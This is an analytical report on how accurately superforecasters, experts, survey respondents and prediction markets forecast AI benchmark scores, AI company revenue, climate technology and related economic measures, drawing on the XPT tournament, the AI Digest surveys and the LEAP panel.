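Forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology. In one question, they forecast the cost of producing hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. In another, they forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air. The signed errors in the table are log ratios, with the sign reversed for the cost question so that a negative number always means less progress than forecast.

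| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome | Signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | −0.51 and −0.76 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −3.47 and −4.09 |

Hydrogen cost two-thirds more than the superforecasters had expected and more than twice what the experts had expected. The errors on air capture were far larger, at factors of 32 and 60, but those factors are very rough because the outcome is a small, rounded number.

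These errors are hard to reconcile with exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend a curve as if it were a straight line. Unless air capture shrank between 2022 and 2024, the superforecasters must have expected it to grow more than twentyfold in about two years, even allowing for the rounding. People with the bias wouldn't forecast such fast growth. They would also expect too small a fall in the cost of hydrogen, but the superforecasters expected too large a fall. Some superforecasters may still have had the bias when they thought about AI, but it can't have dominated their forecasts of technology in general.

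General caution about progress doesn't explain the pattern either. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on all six questions, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and air capture and less accurate on AI. But they still expected too much progress in climate technology. Raising all their technology forecasts to correct for the AI errors would have made the climate forecasts worse.

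The superforecasters provide better evidence than the experts that the direction of people's errors can differ by topic, because the same pool of superforecasters forecast AI scores too low and climate technology too high. The AI experts and climate experts were largely different people, so one group expecting too little from language models and the other too much from hydrogen doesn't show that anyone's errors changed direction.

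The AI and climate questions differed in more than their subject, so the results don't establish that forecasters generally underestimate AI and overestimate other technologies. The AI questions were about what the best system could do, so one impressive system was enough for a high result. The climate questions were about what a technology cost and how widely companies had deployed it. A company has to finance a carbon capture plant, build it, connect it to a power supply and keep it running, and if the plant opens a year late, it captures nothing during that year. If the tournament had asked forecasters to predict the best efficiency any laboratory would achieve in making hydrogen and how many companies would be using language models in 2024, their forecasts might have been too low for hydrogen and too high for language models.

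This alternative matters for economic forecasts because AI revenue and AI's share of working hours also measure adoption. If forecasters generally underestimate what a technology can do and overestimate how quickly people will adopt it, their errors on AI's economic effects could be more like their errors on air capture than their errors on MATH. The analogy is weakened by the difference in how the technologies spread, since a company can offer a new AI model to millions of customers over the internet within days, but a carbon-capture plant has to be built. The XPT results don't settle which comparison is closer, because the published highlights include neither a measure of AI adoption nor a laboratory record in climate technology.

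Hydrogen and air capture are also only two results, and the Institute reported them because they were surprising. They show that forecasters don't always underestimate technology, but they are too few to show that forecasters tend to overestimate it. Costs can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a technology, such as more expensive electricity or higher interest rates, so a forecaster could have judged the technology correctly and still predicted too low a price for hydrogen.

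### Forecasters against simple rules

The Institute also compared the participants with two rules that require no knowledge of any subject. The no-change rule predicts that the latest value will stay the same, and the trend rule predicts that the recent rate of change will continue. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule across the resolved questions.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation of individual accuracy, about the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth. But the median did not beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak.

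The Institute also put some of the questions to a sample of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, who were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Among the participants themselves, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. So the superforecasters' larger errors on AI didn't make them less accurate overall, presumably because they did better on other questions, such as those on hydrogen and air capture.

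The rules did well partly because many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An average over such a set can hide very poor forecasts on a few questions. Suppose 30 of the 38 questions were about slow-changing quantities and 8 about fast-changing ones. A rule has an average penalty of 0.5 on the slow questions and 2.0 on the fast ones, while a person has 0.8 and 1.0. The rule then has the better overall average, 0.82 against 0.84, even though its penalty on the fast questions is twice the person's.

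Most economy-wide measures change slowly, so a panel may forecast labour force participation very accurately for several years without understanding anything about AI. The no-change rule would also be accurate in those years, but it would miss the first year in which AI had a large effect. Accurate forecasts of such measures therefore deserve credit for insight into AI only if they beat the rule.

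The trend rule is harder to assess for AI, because its forecast depends on which trend you extend. A straight line through test scores, a steady rise in log-odds and a constant growth rate in revenue are all trends, and they lead to very different forecasts. The rule's success across 38 mixed questions doesn't show which of them an AI forecaster should use.

Taking the median of several forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove an error that nearly everyone makes. This is how the XPT's median could be much more accurate overall than its individual members while the groups still gave low probabilities to what happened in AI.

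### The tournament's economic questions

The XPT asked about the economy, but several of the most relevant answers won't be known until 2030. Participants forecast the share of US GDP from software and information services, US spending on computer research and development, and labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The first two cover the whole computing industry, so they reflect AI's economic effects less directly than AI companies' revenue does, but more directly than GDP growth does.

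Even in 2030 these answers may be hard to interpret. If AI makes programs much cheaper to write, the software industry could produce far more while its share of GDP falls. A forecaster who underestimated AI might then have forecast too high a share. A rise in computer research spending would be easier to connect with AI, but it could also come from chips or ordinary software.

The tournament's closest equivalent to an early check on AI spending forecasts was a question about the cost of the most expensive training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. For the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. Alexander pointed out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already seemed to have cost about $60 million. If that rough estimate is correct, the superforecasters' log ratio is +0.54, an underprediction like their errors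 on tests, while the experts' is −0.08, almost exactly right. But the question concerned the most expensive run to date, so any costlier run before the end of 2024 would make the superforecasters' error larger and could make the experts' forecast an underprediction too.

The participants may have misjudged what AI companies were already spending, rather than how fast spending would grow. Companies keep their costs secret, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed, so it had probably spent much of the money while the participants were still debating. The discussions don't seem to have helped. On the 2030 version of the question, the experts began far above the superforecasters and then came down by more than the superforecasters went up.

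The cost of a training run is an economic quantity, but it measures what a developer spends, not what customers buy. A company may spend heavily and never earn the revenue it hoped for. An underprediction of this cost therefore supports the view that the superforecasters expected too little of the AI industry, but it doesn't show that they underestimated the industry's sales.

An error about spending could in principle affect forecasts of much larger economic changes. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* uses the tournament's forecasts in an Epoch AI model that estimates when "transformative" AI will arrive. Transformative AI is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model combines trends in computing and algorithms with an estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need. Lower spending means less computation, so the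 model gives a later date. With Epoch AI's default inputs, it gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036.

However, according to the same post, XPT participants would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. When the Institute asked them directly at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070 and the experts gave it 16%. The superforecasters, who had expected lower AI test scores than the experts did, also expected AI to have less effect on the world. This pattern doesn't show that their forecast of transformative AI is wrong, since test scores may be a poor guide to economic value.

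The tournament has no published results for AI revenue, the use of AI at work or any economy-wide effect of AI, so it cannot yet show whether people who underestimated AI test scores also underestimated AI's economic effects. Participants' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so it doesn't help to choose between their views of the distant future.

### A million forecasts on other platforms

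A much larger study gives another reason to doubt that forecasters underestimate technology in general. In October 2026, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The forecasts cover ten years and twelve subjects, and come from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70%. Metaculus collects people's probability estimates without trading.

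Gilead's team mainly tested calibration, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the paper's main result, that the platforms were "overall highly calibrated". Their probabilities were already reliable after the first quarter of a contract's life. As the event approached, forecasts improved mostly because people became better at telling which events would happen.

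The platforms did well on average but were biased on particular subjects. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that they overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it for events in elections. The error on technology is in the same direction as the XPT's errors on hydrogen and air capture, and opposite to its errors on AI tests.

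The size of the technology bias has received less attention than the bias on security. Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, a Hebrew interview with Gilead, reports that security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Gilead said that people were more accurate about war than about peace, and suggested that their hopes for peace influenced their judgement even when they had money at stake. Hope might also explain why forecasters were too optimistic about clean hydrogen, though this can't be checked with the XPT.

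Neither the paper's abstract nor these reports give a direction of bias for economics. A large bias seems unlikely, because Gilead says 80% of the questions concerned sport or economics. If economic events had happened much more often than the platforms' forecasts implied, the overall result would have shown it unless an opposite error in sport had cancelled it out. But most economic questions on such platforms are about things like the next interest-rate decision, and good calibration on those is weak evidence that people can forecast what AI will do to growth over five years.

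The technology result has a similar limitation. It concerns whether particular events happened, and such questions are often about whether a company will launch something by a certain date. Forecasters might overestimate how many launches happen on time and still underestimate how capable the models will be. "Technology" also covers many things besides AI, so the average probability could be too high even if the probabilities for AI progress were too low.

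A bias can make some forecasts too high and others too low. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) studied prices on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices are often too close to 50%. Likely political events happen more often than their prices imply, and unlikely ones less often, so adding a fixed amount to every probability would improve the forecasts for likely events but worsen those for unlikely ones. The study also found that the correction needed depends on the subject and on how far away the event is. A correction estimated from AI test scores may therefore be wrong for next year's AI revenue and for GDP growth in 2030.

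## The 2025 AI Digest survey: benchmark forecasts close, revenue forecast half the outcome

The XPT has no results for AI revenue, but the 2025 AI Digest survey does. Its respondents forecast several benchmark scores quite accurately but predicted only about half of leading AI companies' actual revenue.

### Who answered, and when

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional and asked about the end of 2025.

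The organisers advertised on X, in their newsletter and through their networks, so they mostly reached people who already followed AI closely. Respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030, and Epoch AI reports that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. If they underestimated AI revenue, general scepticism about AI is unlikely to be the reason.

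In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model. It reportedly scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The AI Futures Project counts 138 respondents before the announcement and 275 after it.

### Five benchmarks

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld covers everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and computer science students completed 72.4% of them. As before, a positive error is an underprediction.

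| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | not a percentage |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | +0.03 |

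Lifland's verdict that the respondents were about right holds for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but their forecasts were clearly too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. A Manifold market on the same question, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025*, also settled at 70% to 80%, but it took its answer from AI Digest and so isn't an independent check.

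Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast. An unbiased panel would see at least four outcomes above its median about 19% of the time if the benchmarks were independent, and more often if they share causes. This is at most weak evidence that the respondents tended to forecast test scores too low.

The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate partly by luck. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3's announcement and about 10 points too high after it, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. The later forecasters had overreacted to the news, but the two groups' errors offset each other and the overall median was 40%. If the organisers had closed the survey in mid-December, FrontierMath would have been their clearest example of underprediction.

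Some of the outcomes are also less exact than they look. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks untested newer models might have scored higher.

The written explanations suggest why Cybench was the worst miss. Some respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores and said only that the test was hard. Many others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This mistake about disclosure has no obvious equivalent for revenue, since companies are usually willing to publicise revenue growth.

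### Revenue and public concern

For the revenue question, forecasters predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Binksmith and colleagues left out companies such as Google because their AI revenue would have been hard to separate from the rest. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, a log ratio of +0.64.

The last question was about public concern, measured by Gallup's regular poll asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. About 0.4% had been naming the advance of computers and technology. Respondents expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the outcome was 0.625%, a log ratio of −1.16. Such small percentages are rough, and Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the survey, gives 1% for December 2025 on Planned Obsolescence, which would still make the forecast twice the outcome. Some of the respondents with the highest forecasts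 had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention.

The respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated concern, so their errors on AI's effects in the world went in both directions.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Epoch AI, all three ratings rose. If the events were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance of all three happening, so this is again only a hint of underprediction. The weapons result also involved some judgement, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they wouldn't be able to settle the weapons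 question.

Revenue surprised respondents most, even allowing for their uncertainty. Fewer than two in five gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The revenue ranges contained the outcome 58% of the time, compared with 70% for Cybench, 73% for public concern, 77% for FrontierMath, and 85% to 87% for the other three benchmarks. The OSWorld figure may be based on the uncorrected outcome.

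This result doesn't fit any of the competing answers well. If forecasters had a general habit of underestimating AI, their benchmark forecasts should have been more consistently low. If errors shrank with distance from AI, or were specific to benchmarks, the revenue forecast should have been more accurate than the benchmark forecasts. One revenue figure can't refute any of these answers, but it shows that a good record on benchmarks doesn't guarantee a good revenue forecast. Adjusting the revenue forecast in line with this panel's errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath would have left it at about $16 billion.

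### How much of the revenue error came from an old starting figure

The organisers gave respondents revenue figures that added up to $4.7 billion: $3.6 billion for OpenAI, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. But OpenAI's figure was from August 2024. By the end of that year, annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at OpenAI and about $0.9 billion at Anthropic, a total of $6.4 billion even without xAI.

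The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion that respondents saw. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion. The total error splits neatly in logarithms:

- ln(30.4 ÷ 16) = 0.64, the whole error
- ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) = 0.31, the part from the old starting figure
- ln(30.4 ÷ 21.8) = 0.33, the part from growth, which was 4.75-fold instead of 3.4-fold

On this calculation, the old figure caused roughly half of the error. Epoch AI does a similar calculation using a tripling each year, the top of the range that many respondents described. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still well short of the outcome.

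The even split assumes that respondents treated $4.7 billion as the revenue at the end of 2024. They may have, since the organisers headed the list "Revenue numbers as of the end of 2024". But the list also dated OpenAI's figure to August, and a careful respondent would have allowed for 16 months of growth from then. In that case, if all three companies grew at the same rate, a forecast of $16 billion implies growth of about 2.6 times a year, which is closer to the rates people described. Applying that rate to the correct starting figure gives only about $17 billion, so almost all of the error would come from expecting too little growth. The old figure's share of the error could therefore be anywhere from under a tenth to about half.

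Other numbers on the same list pointed to higher revenue. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Two more eight-month periods of the same growth would have brought it to $18.2 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's revenue had been $0.1 billion in September 2023, and the projected $1 billion meant tenfold growth in 15 months. Another year at that pace would have brought it to $6.3 billion. The total of $24.5 billion differs from the outcome by a log ratio of 0.22, about a third of the panel's error. A trend rule that assumed a constant growth rate would therefore have been more accurate than the median forecaster. The respondents seem to have expected growth to slow, as it usually does in software companies. They had some reason to expect this, because OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion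 to $3.6 billion between June and August.

The organisers also mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. If OpenAI's revenue rose in a straight line from an annualised $5.5 billion, it had to reach an annualised $17.7 billion by the end of the year to produce that total, which is more than the median respondent expected from all three companies combined. Respondents may have distrusted a company's optimism about its own sales, or may not have worked out what the projection implied.

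Much of the unexpected growth came from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that since each company first reached $1 billion in revenue, OpenAI's revenue has grown about 3.4 times a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. OpenAI's rate is almost exactly the multiple that the panel implicitly applied to all three companies. At those rates, the two companies' combined revenue would have grown from $6.4 billion to $27.7 billion in a year, but would have ended about $6 billion lower if Anthropic had grown only as fast as OpenAI. The growth part of the error therefore reflects one company's success more than a mistake about the whole industry, which makes it weaker evidence of a general habit of underestimating growth.

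Bad starting figures affected the benchmark questions too. The organisers gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a rise of 1.11 in log-odds. The same rise from 45% gives 71%, which would remove about 40% of the error. On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents started from o3's 71.7%, but that was the best of five attempts and the survey counted only first attempts. On FrontierMath, the starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, never measured more than 18.7% for o3.

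In all four cases, the forecasts erred in the same direction as the starting figures. Both were too low for Cybench and revenue, and too high for SWE-Bench Verified and the later group's answers on FrontierMath. With only four cases, this could be chance, and some respondents worked from the older 55% figure on SWE-Bench Verified. But if the starting figures caused much of the error, the two underpredictions are weaker evidence about the forecasters' habits, because they partly reflect the data the forecasters received. Epoch AI likewise suggests that people forecast AI's effects in the world less well partly because they had worse data to extrapolate from.

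### Whether respondents misread "annualised"

Another possible explanation is that respondents forecast the companies' total revenue for 2025 instead of December's revenue times twelve. If annualised revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies took in about $15 billion over the year, which is close to the median forecast.

Still, most respondents probably didn't make this mistake. The question defined the term, and the organisers pointed out that OpenAI's projected total for 2025 implied a higher annualised figure by December. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that people gave for their revenue forecasts. Nine referred explicitly to annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. This is weak evidence, because only about one in ten of the 317 people who answered the question explained their answer.

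Misreading the term also wouldn't necessarily have changed the forecast. Cotra says she thought the question was about total revenue, but she concluded that she must have multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected. The starting figure was annualised, so her forecast of $17 billion was too, even though it was very close to the 2025 total. Lifland makes the same point about anyone who forecast growth as a multiple of the starting figure.

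### The same questions on Metaculus

Metaculus hosted the survey's questions from December 2024 and let people change their answers throughout 2025, so its forecasts look too high or too low depending on the date they are taken from.

The median forecasts on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* were at one point 14% for FrontierMath, 52% for OSWorld, 62% for Cybench, 77% for SWE-Bench Verified, 1.01 for RE-Bench and $19.7 billion for revenue. These must predate o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath, because nobody who accepted that score would forecast a best score of 14%. All six medians were too low, but only three to five people had answered each question.

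After o3, the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) had a median of 65.7%. Even their 25th percentile, 52%, was well above the outcome. The median of the seven forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $15.7 billion, lower than before o3. So o3 had raised the FrontierMath forecast by about 50 points but apparently had not raised the revenue forecast. That would suggest that changes in benchmark forecasts have very little effect on revenue forecasts, though the change could also come from new people joining. The revenue forecasters were suitably unsure, since their 75th percentile was $29.8 billion, just below the outcome.

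In their last recorded forecasts, Metaculus users had moved to 42.4% on FrontierMath and $29.8 billion on revenue. Both are close to the outcomes, but users could make them after companies had published most of the year's results, so they can't be compared with forecasts made a year ahead.

A set of questions from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which used the survey's wording, has firmer dates. Two of its benchmark questions were open only from 9 to 17 February 2025. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025), the median of ten forecasts was 94.2%, more than 13 points too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2025), which was about RE-Bench, the median of ten forecasts was 1.45, and the outcome was 1.13. Both outcomes were below the group's 25th percentile. But on the team's revenue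 question, which presumably ran at about the same time, the median of nine forecasts was $18.2 billion, 40% too low.

Forecasts in the survey were too high for benchmarks and too low for revenue. The group is too small to show that this pattern is common, and its members had probably discussed AI with one another. But the results do show that people can forecast revenue too low without underestimating what AI models can do.

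### The 2026 edition

The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and closed it on 25 January. They can't score it until the year ends. Manifold has markets on many of the same questions, and Cotra published her own forecasts for several of the quantities in January.

One question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. Cotra noted that the best score was 154 and forecast 169 for the end of 2026. In the spring, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* considered 170 to 175 the most likely range. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, so progress has been slightly faster than Cotra's forecast implied and close to what the traders expected.

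Another measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. When the best model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. This resembles Todd's habit of averaging an old trend with a new one. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, from five hours to about 40. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra writes that by early March she already thought her forecast was clearly too low.

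The final size of that error may never be known, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its May estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. In the spring, traders' median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* was just under four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May, using a stricter version of the measure that requires models to succeed 80% of the time.

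Cotra expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the most important problem, the same figure that was too high for 2025. The new survey also has a question about whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave about a 60% chance that the drawbacks would lead by at least 10 percentage points.

Cotra's median revenue forecast was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She called this a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her $30.5 billion baseline, and a fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion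 a year. If both reports are right, the two companies together had passed her median with three months of the year left, even without xAI.

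## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: one panel on test scores, work and revenue

Anyone could answer the AI Digest survey, and most of those who did already followed AI closely. LEAP chose its experts and asked them about test scores as well as investment, jobs and the use of AI at work. Its panel clearly underestimated progress on two tests. The panel also seems to have underestimated AI's share of working hours, and superforecasters probably underestimated AI companies' revenue.

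### The panel and its questions

LEAP's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It weights the public's answers to match the US population, but most of these people were especially engaged participants in earlier studies, so they may take more care than the average American. Turnout is high. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

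The panel's forecasts show little sign that economists expect less AI progress than people who build AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the four kinds of expert with each other on every question where one direction clearly means faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If the panel's benchmark forecasts are too low, economists who know little about AI are probably not the reason.

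LEAP calls each survey a wave. The table lists the main questions about tests and the economy.

| Wave | When | Subject | Benchmark questions | Economic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | June to autumn 2025 | General progress, science, adoption | FrontierMath | AI-assisted work hours, private investment, electricity, white-collar jobs |
| 4 | November to December 2025 | AI research and development | LiveCodeBench Pro | Junior hiring, company valuations, data centres |
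| 5 to 7 | Early 2026 | Security, economic effects, robotics | ForecastBench | AI's economic effects |
| 8 | April to May 2026 | Timelines | METR's 80% time horizon | None highlighted |
| 9 | May to June 2026 | Risks | None highlighted | Losses from cybercrime |
| 10 | June to July 2026 | Benefits | None highlighted | GDP growth, the value of AI to its users |

LEAP's last two waves were mostly about AI's effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute describes them in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. LEAP is separate from the survey in which Karger and colleagues asked economists about growth and employment.

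Most of LEAP's economic questions are about 2030 or later, so it will be years before anyone knows whether the forecasts are far too high or far too low. The median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion, which is growth of only 12% a year. The median forecast for white-collar employment is 2% growth by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. Wave 4 added questions on the total capacity of very large data centres and on the share of new hires at top technology companies who have at most a year's experience. The median expert expects the capacity to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, and the share of new hires to stay near 7%.

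### FrontierMath

The median expert predicted that AI systems would solve 75% of FrontierMath's problems by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The best score to date can't fall, so both forecasts were too low, with errors in log-odds of at least +1.65 for the experts and +2.75 for the public. But LEAP's rules require scores on the original problems, and Todd doesn't say whether the 94% comes from those.

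Murphy and colleagues report that about 23% of experts and 6% of the public gave median forecasts of at least 90%. The score of 94% was therefore higher than the median forecasts of at least 77% of experts and 94% of the public. These percentages rank the result among different people's median forecasts, but they don't show how unlikely any one expert thought it was. An expert with a median of 75% may have given a substantial chance to a score above 90%.

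LEAP also asked about the end of 2025, and that question has closed. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, remembers forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and says this was higher than most. The panel had seen a starting score of 19%, so the median forecast for the end of 2025 was presumably between 19% and 32%. The outcome was 40%, so the error would be between +0.35 and +1.05.

The AI Digest respondents answered at least half a year earlier, and their median forecast of 40% for the same date was almost exactly right. Many of them had seen OpenAI's own result for o3, which was higher than the 19% that LEAP's panel saw. The panel's forecast may have been too low partly because it started from this lower number. The panel may also have known less about AI than AI Digest's readers, or been less inclined to expect rapid progress.

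### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems that its makers keep changing. LEAP panelists forecast the best AI score on the hardest group of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

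GPT-5.2 got that score on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment below the Institute's post, this set has only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, four models had apparently solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems out of 15.

With so few problems, luck matters a great deal. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it would still solve five or more about one time in 20. With several such models, the chance that at least one did so would be higher. The comment makes a similar point about the jump from one problem to five, since AI systems had already solved three between them and GPT-5.2 added only two. The forecast still missed, because the question was about the best score, but the result is weaker evidence that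 the experts misjudged AI's programming ability.

Todd gives a much higher outcome, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the problem set. Eight of 15 problems is 53.3%, so his figure could come from the same set or another of the same size, but ten of 19 also rounds to 53%. Unless both scores come from the same problems, the difference between 33% and 53% may reflect an easier set instead of a better model.

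The changing problems can also push the outcome up. The Institute says that later sets may produce lower scores but that the question will still settle at 33% or more, so an unusually easy quarter can raise the final answer but a hard one can't lower it. A forecaster who predicted the rate of AI improvement correctly but considered only a typical set would forecast too low. The experts' forecast for 2026 was well below both reported scores. The error is +1.12 in log-odds if the outcome stays at 33% and +1.94 if it is 53%.

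### METR's 80% time horizon

In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, using the version that requires models to succeed 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

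That was already above the public's median and only slightly below the other two, with more than seven months left. The question is still open, so we can't yet say that experts or superforecasters underpredicted. But the forecasts look low compared with the recent trend. To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. If it doubled every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, it would reach six hours.

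The panel also expected progress to be much slower after 2026. The median expert expected AI systems to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight in four years means doubling about every three years. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a doubling about every 20 months, and the median member of the public expected it in 2037. These calculations combine the medians of two separate questions, so they may not describe anybody's view. Still, the typical forecaster doesn't seem to have expected the recent exponential trend, or even half its pace, to continue after 2026.

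### AI's share of working hours

Todd says that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025 and that the measured share was 5.7%. The log ratio of the measured share to the forecast is +0.35, and the error in log-odds is +0.37. If the comparison is sound, the panel underestimated a measure of actual use, and developers' efforts to raise test scores don't explain that error.

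But the panel had seen a figure of 2% for AI's share of working hours in November 2024, which a later version of the research raised to about 4.1%. Forecasters who answered 4% apparently expected the share to double, while the revised figures imply that it grew by only 39%. If the panel had seen 4.1% and still expected a doubling, it would have forecast 8.2%, which is proportionally about as far above the outcome as the real forecast was below it. If it had expected an increase of two percentage points, it would have forecast 6.1%, which is slightly too high.

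So the panel was too low on the level of AI use and perhaps too high on its growth. Which of these is the real error depends on how people reached their answers. A manager who ignored the 2% starting figure and forecast 4% from what she saw in her own company did underestimate AI use. But forecasters who doubled the 2% were too low because they had been given the wrong starting figure. They were probably common, since few people have an independent idea of how many working hours involve AI.

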